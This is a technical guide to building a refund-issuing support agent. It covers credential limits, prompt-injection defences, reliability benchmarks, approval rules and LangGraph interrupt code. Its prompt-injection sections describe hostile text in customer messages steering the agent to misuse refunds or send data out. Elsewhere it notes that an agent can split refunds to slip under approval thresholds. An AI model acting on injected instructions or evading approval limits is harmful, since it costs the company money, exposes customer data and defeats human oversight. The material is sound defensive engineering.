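Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs for its job. For the support agent, the developer could start with separate credentials. `find_charges` gets a key that can only read payments. The key for sending refunds stays on the server that runs `issue_refund`, where neither the model nor any other tool can read it. The agent has no tool for running commands, and its software runs in a sandbox without access to other teams' files.

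The refund server can also enforce a daily total. With a limit of €2,000, a faulty agent could still send four wrong refunds of €480, but the server would block a fifth, so the agent couldn't empty the account overnight.

Shared and long-lived tokens are especially risky. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers can steal tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share among agents or protect poorly, and then use them to act under a trusted agent's identity. If every tool has its own token, an organisation can revoke one without disabling the other tools, and can tell from its records which tool made a request.

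These limits mean that somebody has to create, renew and keep track of the extra keys, and the agent will sometimes fail at reasonable requests, such as a refund of €520. The same agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that rules out all refunds. Small refunds under a firm daily limit seem a defensible exception, because the company can work out the most it could lose in a day.

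### Prompt injection

Other people can also cause the model to make mistakes, through prompt injection. The model reads the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the tool results as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. If an email, a web page or a customer record contains text written to look like an instruction, the model may follow it.

Limiting an agent's credentials reduces the damage it can do, but it can still misuse the access it legitimately has. The MCP maintainers use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The support agent has all three, since it reads payment records, reads customers' messages and sends email, and it can also send money.

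None of these tools looks alarming by itself, so the maintainers argue that risk should be judged for the whole session rather than for each tool. Adding a harmless web search to an agent that already handles private data and sends email can complete a dangerous combination. Tool annotations don't help the model resist malicious instructions, because they describe tools and don't affect how the model reads text.

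### Designs that limit what a tool result can influence

The more dependable defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and restrict what can follow.

One model reads the customer's message but has no tools. It can return only a few fixed fields, such as a date, an amount and a category, and ordinary code checks them. The part of the system that sends refunds never receives the message itself.

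If an agent's plan is written in advance, text that the agent reads later can't add steps to it. That text may still affect the content of a step, for example by changing which charge the model picks. The developer therefore also has to protect the arguments passed to tools, for instance by having code take the email address from the customer's account.

To track untrusted text, the software treats a session as tainted once the agent has read outside material. It then blocks any action that could send data out, or requires a person to approve it. Several MCP proposals open in March 2026 would add labels to support this kind of rule.

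**Removing a capability.** The agent still has access to private data and customers' messages, but it can send only standard emails to the address on file, so it can't choose the recipient or write its own text.

Each design costs something, and which cost matters depends on the tickets. Here is how four set-ups would deal with three versions of the refund request:

| Design | Plain duplicate | "One charge may be my brother's" | "I no longer use that email address" |
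|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Handles it | Loses the remark, unless there is a field for it | Loses the remark, unless there is a field for it |
| Fixed plan | Handles it | Can't add a question to the customer | Can't add a step to confirm the new address |
| Approval after untrusted text | Waits for a person | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |
| Standard emails to the address on file | Handles it | Can send a standard question | Writes to an address she doesn't read |

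Tracking untrusted text suits agents that only occasionally read outside material. A support agent starts every ticket by reading a customer's message, so every session would be tainted from the start and a person would have to approve every refund and email. An agent that prepares work for people to approve may still save time, but it isn't the product the company set out to build.

Filtering tool results preserves more of an agent's usefulness but gives less protection. The NSA recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and checking it for excessive length, forbidden terms and signs of injected instructions. It also cautions that security proxies made for MCP are still immature. A filter may miss an injected instruction in unfamiliar wording. It may also hold up a legitimate customer request, such as "please refund this immediately and confirm by email",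 because the request is also an instruction.

For plain duplicate charges, fixed fields with a box for "anything unusual" lose very little information. Code handles the tickets where the box is empty, and a person handles the others, such as the brother's order and the new email address. A deceptive ticket can still cause the model to leave the box empty, so the refund server must still limit refund amounts and check each refund against the order records.

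## How reliably agents finish long tasks

A €500 cap limits the loss from one wrong refund, but the support desk also needs to know how many runs will fail. Longer runs are more likely to fail because each extra step can go wrong.

### Compounding errors

In the simplest model, a run has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the run, so the run succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the refund's four model calls all succeed about 96% of the time, but a 50-step run succeeds only about 61% of the time. To finish 95% of 50-step runs, an agent would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

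Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates how often agents finish long tasks, because agents can correct some of their mistakes. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps but corrects four out of five errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and about 90% of 50-step runs succeed. Correction works for a failed search, which the agent can repeat, but not for an email it has already sent.

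Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose again that 1% of steps fail. If the failures are spread at random, 61% of 50-step runs have none. That share rises to 99% if every step fails in 1% of runs, perhaps because the agent misread the request at the start, and none fail in the rest.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models and concluded that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. In their example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the short tasks. If tasks of half an hour to two hours have four times as many steps, the formula predicts that the model would complete 33% of them, but it completed 22%.

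However, the same calculation for the other models shows that eight of the ten did better on those longer tasks than the formula predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% of them, compared with a predicted 74%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to agents persisting in an early mistake, but this can't explain them, because the formula already assumes that one mistake ruins the run. The longer tasks probably had harder steps as well as more of them.

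The time a person needs for a task is also only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. When partly finished work earned credit, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document scores barely changed.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

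An average success rate doesn't tell the support desk whether an agent that handled a ticket correctly today would do so again tomorrow. The measure for this is pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at one task all succeed. If a team runs the task n times and c attempts succeed, its estimate is

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula takes every possible group of k attempts and gives the share that contains only successes. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 4, that is 70 / 210, or one third. Raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives 0.41 instead, and with so few trials this shortcut is too high on average. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

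Two agents with the same success rate can have different values of pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tickets and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving each ticket. For k = 4, the first scores 80% and the second 41%. The first is much easier to manage, because the company can learn which tickets to send to a person. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures this consistency by dividing pass^k by the success rate, which gives 1 for the first agent and about 0.5 for the second.

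Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick the best attempt, such as writing code against a set of tests, but it overstates the reliability of an agent that sends refunds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54% of a group of 48 analytical tasks, and all three right on 31%.

### Customer-service benchmarks

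Tau-bench is the best-known test of support agents. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to resolve the request with tools while following the company's policy. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 15 tools, seven of which change data, and 115 tasks, including cancellations, returns and exchanges.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%. These figures are dated, but they illustrate how errors cluster on particular tasks. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

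While translating the benchmark into Japanese, Yano, Hirako and colleagues found two faults in the original (*J-tau*, October 2026). About 10% of airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't specify which payment card to use. The scoring also left out attempts in which the agent kept returning empty or malformed replies. When those were counted as failures, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score on the airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

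The table gives success rates in English with the corrected scoring, on the tasks that needed no repair.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3% | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.5% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.0% | 84.2% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 65.8% | 76.6% |

These scores are averages over three attempts, not pass^3, which is the share of tasks an agent completes on all three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^3 on retail should be between 56%, if every task is equally hard, and 82.5%, if the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Yano and colleagues did not test GPT-6, and they tested Claude Fable 5 only in Japanese, where it scored 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on telecom.

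The simulated customer, rather than the agent, causes some of the remaining failures. When a judging model reviewed GLM-5.2's 63 failed retail attempts in Japanese, it attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. The simulated customer seems to follow its script less faithfully in Japanese than in English, so it may cause fewer failures in English.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task from tau-bench's airline part and GAIA, a test of general assistants. They used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

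The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low for every model, and newer models did not reliably improve on it across the two benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but a model can also be consistent by failing every attempt.

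The models handled simulated technical faults well, but many gave different results when the same request was reworded. A support agent might therefore handle "refund the duplicate" correctly and fail on "I've paid twice". On tau-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke fewer rules and serious violations were rare, though another model identified the violations from transcripts, so the counts depend on its accuracy.

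Averages also don't show which tickets are hard. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026) points to requests with linked goals, fallback instructions or changes to company records. By this standard, Customer 4471's plain duplicate charge is easy, while a request like "Refund charge B, unless it was my brother's, in which case put the order in his name" is much harder.

### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures how a model's success depends on the length of a task, defined as the time a skilled human takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by having the model attempt each task several times, fitting a curve to the results and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

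Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide (5.3 to 66 hours), partly because METR had few very long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Progress is less even on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

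METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent with that horizon fails half its attempts at tasks that take 12 hours for skilled people who are new to the project. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. That failure rate may be acceptable for code that someone will test before using it, but it is too high for sending refunds.

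METR also publishes an 80% horizon. It gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A rough calculation shows how short it might be. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, then

```
odds of success = (h / t)^b
```

where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and b sets the steepness. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of h. Odds of 4 to 1 at that length make b about 0.86, and odds of 99 to 1 then require a task about 207 times shorter than h. For a 12-hour horizon, that is about three and a half minutes. The ratio of a fifth is invented, and the curve may not hold so far from the measured tasks, but a long 50% horizon is clearly compatible with frequent failures on short jobs.

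Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Some critics think the horizons exaggerate what agents do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons he projects from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. His projections depend on scores from a separate capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. It is still plausible that the horizons are too high for real work, because METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

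A support desk can measure high reliability more easily than METR can, because it has thousands of short, similar tickets. If an agent got 1% of refund tickets wrong, it would have about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly. A test with 300 correct runs in a row would therefore give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided that the test tickets resemble later ones.

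### What developers complain about

Benchmarks mostly test models. The largest source on problems with the frameworks themselves is *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It draws on 1,575 open-source agent projects and 8,710 developer discussions from GitHub, up to July 2025, and sorts the problems into four groups. Its introduction and results section give different figures.

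| Problem | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a task properly | 25.6% | 21.63% |
| Tools and outside services | 14% | 25.61% |
| Performance, including lost memory | 25% | 16.03% |
| Version conflicts | Over 23% | 23.53% |

The introduction gives 25.6% for problems with ending tasks, while the results give 25.61% for problems with tools, so one of these figures may have the wrong label. Only the figure for version conflicts is consistent between the two sections. The safest reading is that all four problems are common but their order is uncertain.

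The termination problems include agents repeatedly calling a tool, or each other, until they reach a limit. In their experiments, Khanal and colleagues stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. Even a second identical call to `issue_refund` should be blocked or require a person's approval.

Complaint counts show what developers spend time on, but not how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs produced the 8,710 discussions. Popular frameworks attract more complaints because they have more users. In a second set of discussions, which Wang and colleagues gathered to compare ten frameworks, 6,006 concerned LangChain, 978 LangGraph and 224 CrewAI, but these counts don't show which framework is the most reliable. Developers also report crashes and broken installations more readily than mistakes that are hard to notice. If an agent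 refunds the wrong charge and gets a valid confirmation, developers may never report it on GitHub.

The labels also add some uncertainty. GPT-4 summarised each discussion in a sentence, and the researchers checked 500 of the summaries by hand. The study did not cover closed-source company projects, where most refund agents presumably run.

### Whether frameworks are worth using

One argument against frameworks is that they hide what the agent is doing. About 42% of developers in Wang and colleagues' comparison said that LangChain's nested abstractions slowed them down on complex or unusual requirements. One described going through seven layers of code to make a single change. If the support agent emails a customer before her refund goes through, a developer who wrote the agent as a plain loop can read the whole loop to find out why. With a framework, the cause may be in a default setting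 or in prompt text that the developer never wrote.

Frameworks also depend on other libraries, and updates to those libraries can break a working agent. Wang and colleagues describe build failures in LangChain after a new version of Pydantic, a data-checking library, and conflicts between `langchain-core` and LangGraph. CrewAI avoids some of these problems by requiring exact versions of certain libraries, but this makes it harder to combine with other software. A team can freeze all its library versions, but it will eventually need a security fix that is only available in a newer one.

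Stronger models also weaken one of the original arguments for frameworks, since they seem to gain less from elaborate planners.

An agent with a better model still needs saved state, a record of each step and an approval gate. Wei makes the related criticism that in the plain loop, the order of steps exists only in the model's context, nothing limits how the model may respond to a failure, and the model can change its plan without leaving a record of the old one.

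The two sides are therefore arguing partly about different products. The critics are probably right about agents that only summarise documents. But the refund agent needs saved state and approval gates, which justify using a framework or an engine such as Temporal, even if neither makes the model more accurate.

### The same model in different software

Testing whether a framework makes an agent more accurate requires keeping the model fixed. Khanal and colleagues ran each of ten models in a plain ReAct loop and in the same loop with a notebook for saving observations. On longer tasks, the notebook either lowered each model's partial-credit score or made no difference. The researchers suggest that writing and rereading notes used up steps and context that the models needed for the task.

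METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after replacing its own evaluation software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. METR changed its set of tasks at the same time, so this is only weak evidence that the software has little effect on the estimates.

Kim's group found that larger design changes, such as using a team instead of a single agent, can matter a great deal. But developers can build either design in LangGraph or CrewAI, so the results can guide the choice of design but not of framework. Rabanser and colleagues used one set-up per benchmark and acknowledge that another might have produced a different reliability profile.

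Wei has proposed a seven-group experiment to separate the effects of planning, graph structure and recovery methods, but hasn't run it. A fair comparison of LangGraph and CrewAI would also need the same prompts, retry settings and step limits. For the support desk, it should include mid-run server failures, because agents built on two frameworks could choose the right charge equally often and still differ in how many customers they pay twice after a restart.

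## Deciding which actions need human approval

Some wrong refunds will get past both the model and the server's checks, so the support desk has to decide which actions a person should review first. Having someone approve every action would use up most of the time the agent saves. The main consideration is how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on whether anyone can undo it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

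*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions that change something into three classes. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent can delete a file it created. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but another action can offset it, as when an agent books a ticket and later cancels it for a fee. An action is irreversible if no other action can offset it well enough, or if the only one available costs too much.

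Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Here is how four hard cases come out:

| Action | Remedy | Class | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with the wrong delivery date | Send a correction | Compensable | Irreversible if it contains another customer's data |
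| Refund of the wrong €480 charge | Ask the customer to pay it back | Irreversible in practice | Reversible while the refund is still in a queue |
| Deleted row with a backup | Restore the row | Reversible | Irreversible if the backup is missing or out of date |
| Published secret key | Replace the key | Irreversible | Compensable if the company can show that nobody used it |

Researchers disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can write again, while Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The email's content seems a better guide than either rule. A second email can correct a wrong date, but it can't undo the disclosure of someone's payment history to a stranger. A support desk that lets the model write freely can't know in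 advance which kind of email it will produce, so the desk should treat them all as irreversible.

An action that can be undone from a backup is less safe than it looks. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file after an agent's edit erased any work a colleague had added since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. To reverse a deletion, the support desk therefore has to restore only the deleted row, not yesterday's entire database.

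### Why the tool's name is not enough

The same tool can belong to different classes depending on how and where it is used. `send_email` is fairly harmless when it writes to the supervisor and much less so when it writes to a customer. Closing a browser tab may or may not destroy unsaved text, depending on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened tabs, unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three.

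Their classifier therefore applies rules to a call's arguments and treats a call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Developers need to write such rules narrowly. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

Classifying tools also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list rates 62% of its 536 tools as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, only 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company can settle those questions for its own tools.

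### How often agents act irreversibly

Irreversible actions seem rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

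Claude estimated these figures by classifying each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. When Anthropic checked a set of classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore probably too high for the involvement Claude could observe, although some customers may review actions in software that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the apparent financial trades may never have happened.

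The 0.8% figure for irreversible calls is a poor guide for a support desk. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a long coding run with hundreds of file edits adds far more calls to the sample than a short refund. In the refund run, two of the three tool calls are irreversible. The percentages also don't show whether a person approved the irreversible calls.

Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, partly because of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but its argument is reasonable for code, which people can test and revise. It doesn't apply to refunds, because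 a single tool call sends the money before anyone can interrupt.

### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let r be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of the review and the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still loses p × (1 − r) × L on average, through the mistakes that the reviewer misses. Asking is cheaper when

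```
c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L
```

which simplifies to

```
p × r × L > c
```

Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, each wrong refund loses €480, and each review costs €2. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × €480 = €8.64 per request, which is more than the review costs. If the catch rate is only 15%, the saving falls to €1.44 and the review loses money. The break-even catch rate is about 21%, so a team that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether requiring approval saves money.

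Reversibility affects the rule by changing L. For a reversible action, L is only the time and money needed to notice the mistake and undo it. For a compensable action, L is the time and money needed for the compensating action, plus any harm that remains.

The chance of error, p, should be estimated for each ticket rather than averaged across all of them. If the customer mentions her brother's order, p might be 20%, and even the reviewer who catches only 15% of mistakes would save €14.40. Sending unusual tickets to a person can therefore be worthwhile even when sending every ticket isn't.

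This is a version of the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977. The model assumes a perfect reviewer, so the company asks for approval whenever p exceeds c / L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the errors that remain after review. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* includes a third option, doing nothing. Horvitz's calendar assistant acted when it was confident of what the user wanted, asked when it was less sure, and otherwise did nothing. Similarly, a refund agent with little evidence of a duplicate could pass the ticket on without proposing a refund.

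### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject correct actions. If they reject 5% of correct refunds and each of these rejections costs €30 in staff time and goodwill, requiring approval costs another 0.98 × 0.05 × €30 = €1.47 per request. The careful reviewer still saves more money than the review costs, but by a smaller margin.

Averages are also a bad guide to losses that a company couldn't survive. Suppose a tool has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a database worth €1 million. Even a perfect reviewer would save only €1 per call on average, so by this rule the company shouldn't pay €2 for a review. The company should still block the tool or require approval, particularly since a few hundred test runs aren't enough to tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a thousand.

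The rule treats each request separately, but every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the software sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones went ahead, compared with 22% when it sent only 72% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. But r may change as requests pile up, and a company that starts requiring approval for trivial actions may make its review of refunds less reliable.

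Waiting has a similar effect on c. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that need information from the same person. It proves that no method that scores each agent's question separately always gives the best order, because answering one question delays the rest. Approval requests compete for a person's time in the same way.

Mistakes can also spread when later actions build on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review. Under the simple rule, no actions would need review, but when the model includes the spread of errors, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

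### Allow, ask and deny rules

A company can't work out p, r and L afresh for every call, so it turns its estimates into standing rules. An allow rule lets a call run, an ask rule sends it to a person, and a deny rule blocks it. For the support agent, they might be:

```
deny   issue_refund   if the amount is over €500
                      or the charge already has a refund
ask    issue_refund   if the amount is over €110
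                      or the message contains anything unusual
allow  issue_refund   until automatic refunds reach €500 that day
allow  find_charges
ask    any call that matches none of these rules
```

The €110 threshold comes from the decision rule. With a 2% error rate and a 90% catch rate, a €2 review breaks even at €2 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about €111. With a 15% catch rate, it breaks even at about €667, which is above the €500 cap, so the amount alone would never justify asking for approval.

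When two rules conflict, the order in which software checks them can decide which one applies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a developer denies all refunds but allows those under €20, the agent can't issue any refunds.

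An agent can also get around a threshold on single calls by splitting an action into smaller ones. If it may refund up to €110 without approval, it could refund €480 in five parts, either by mistake or by following instructions in an attacker's message. The threshold should therefore apply to the total per charge and per customer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses the same problem with an approval screen that shows reviewers how a request is linked to the actions before it.

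An ask rule, which makes the agent request approval before acting, only postpones the decision, so it helps to settle the easy cases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Over a simulated day of 18 actions, the rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants with rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who decided every case.

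*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action. This is a sensible starting point for a new agent, but it would require a person to approve every routine receipt. Under the decision rule, a standard email that can contain only a verified refund number doesn't need approval, even though nobody can unsend it.

Requiring approval only for high-severity actions reduces the number of requests but can miss more harmful actions. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval policies to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs, requiring approval for every change produced 1,895 requests, while requiring it only for high-severity actions produced 1,087. In 29 runs, an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Requiring approval for every change would have stopped 18 of those actions for review,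 compared with 9 under the high-severity policy.

### Approving a plan, an action or a finished output

A reviewer can check the agent's work at different points. A plan for the refund might read "find the duplicate, refund it, email the customer". A supervisor would probably approve that, but the plan doesn't specify which charge to refund, so the agent could still refund the wrong one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about plans in general, and adds that asking for approval after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control".

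In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed checked the result after the agent had finished. This suits unreleased code and would suit a draft email, but not a refund, which the agent would already have issued.

The best place for the refund agent's approval gate is after the lookup, just before `issue_refund`. The approval request can then show charge B, the amount, both orders and the customer's message. It can also include the email, provided the software sends the email only if the refund succeeds, so the supervisor makes one decision instead of two. Plan approval is more useful for a long job, such as a disputed year of charges, where it can stop the agent from spending hours on the wrong accounts. Each refund at the end of that job still needs its own check.

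### Ways to avoid the question

Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, so developers have to change the tools. Several changes make mistakes easier to undo or spot, so the agent can ask for approval less often.

A preview simulates an action and shows what it would change. It doesn't replace approval, but it can help reviewers catch more mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. A reviewer can judge "Refund €480 for charge B; order 2 will then be unpaid" much more easily than a tool call with a charge ID.

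An agent can prepare a draft and leave the final step to a person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting an email or a filing as fully reversible, moving funds as irreversible, and a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible. Delaying execution creates such a window for other actions. The support desk could hold refunds until five o'clock and cancel any found to be wrong, much as Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours. The delay is useful only if something during it can reveal a mistake, such as a second check against the order records or a customer's reply that charge B was her brother's.

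With soft deletion, the software hides a record and erases it later, so restoring it doesn't require a backup. Soft deletion offers no protection if the agent can also delete records permanently, or if other programs act on the record's absence before someone restores it.

With a spending cap, the company accepts some mistakes in advance. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget as an alternative to asking about each compensable action. For small refunds, this can cost less than reviewing each one. Ten automatic refunds of €50 use up the €500 daily allowance. At a 2% error rate, the company loses €10 a day on average, while reviewing all ten would cost €20.

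## How LangGraph and CrewAI pause for approval

Customer 4471's refund is above the €110 threshold, so the run has to stop before `issue_refund` and wait for a supervisor. LangGraph and CrewAI can both do this, but they also have features that look like approval gates but don't work as such. With CrewAI's simplest review option, for example, the supervisor reviews the refund only after it has been issued.

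### LangGraph's interrupt

A LangGraph developer creates an approval gate by calling the function `interrupt()` inside a node. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the call needs a checkpointer, a thread ID and a request made of plain data such as text and numbers. The pause works like this:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with the request, for example the charge and the customer's orders.
2. `interrupt()` raises a special exception. In Python, an exception usually signals an error and breaks off the code that was running. Here it takes the run out of the node, and LangGraph catches it.
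3. The checkpointer saves the state under the thread ID.
4. LangGraph returns the request to the program that started the run, which shows it to a supervisor.
5. The run waits indefinitely.
6. Once the supervisor has decided, the support software calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer, in the form `Command(resume=answer)`.
7. LangGraph restarts the node from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of raising the exception, and the node carries on.

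No program has to keep running during step 5, because the state is in the database. The supervisor can answer the next morning, and a different server can finish the run. With `InMemorySaver`, which most of LangChain's examples use, a restart would lose the paused run. A request nobody answers stays open forever, so the support desk needs its own list of open requests and a rule for old ones.

Here is a gate for the refund graph, written as a new node between `decide` and `refund`:

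```python
class Decision(BaseModel):
    approved: bool
    note: str | None = None

def approve(state) -> Command[Literal["refund", "__end__"]]:
    decision = interrupt(
        {"question": "Send this refund?",
         "charge": state["duplicate"],
         "charges": state["charges"],
         "orders": state["orders"],
         "message": state["message"]},
        response_schema=Decision)
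    if decision.approved:
        return Command(goto="refund")
    return Command(goto=END, update={"log": ["Refund refused"]})
```

The developer also changes `next_step` to return `"approve"` instead of `"refund"`, and adds a field to the state for the customer's message. If the supervisor refuses, the run ends without sending the email, and a person takes over the ticket.

The support software handles the other side of the pause:

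```python
result = app.invoke(request, config, durability="sync")
pending = result["__interrupt__"][0]
show_supervisor("ticket-8821", pending.value)

# later, possibly on another server
app.invoke(Command(resume={"approved": True}), config, durability="sync")
```

The `response_schema` line, which needs LangGraph 1.2.12 or later, makes LangGraph check the answer before the node uses it. Without a schema, `interrupt()` returns whatever the software sent. LangChain's basic approval example only tests whether the answer counts as true, so the text "no" would count as approval, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. With the `Decision` schema, Pydantic converts "no" to false and rejects an answer it can't interpret, after which the software can send a corrected one. If the developer supplies the schema as a plain JSON description instead, LangGraph passes it on for display but doesn't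 check answers against it.

`interrupt()` takes its answer from whichever program resumes the thread, and a schema can't establish who gave that answer, so the support software has to check that the person is allowed to approve refunds. When a company keeps approvals in a separate system, LangChain advises treating the answer as a sign that somebody has come back to the task, and looking up the actual decision in that system.

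A developer's own error handling can accidentally catch the special exception that `interrupt()` raises to pause the run. Developers often put code that might fail in a `try` block followed by `except Exception`, so that an error doesn't crash the program. If `interrupt()` is called inside that `try` block, the exception is caught there, the approval request never reaches LangGraph, and the node continues with the line after the block. If that line sends the refund, the refund goes out without approval. LangChain advises keeping `interrupt()` out of such blocks or catching only specific errors, such as network failures.

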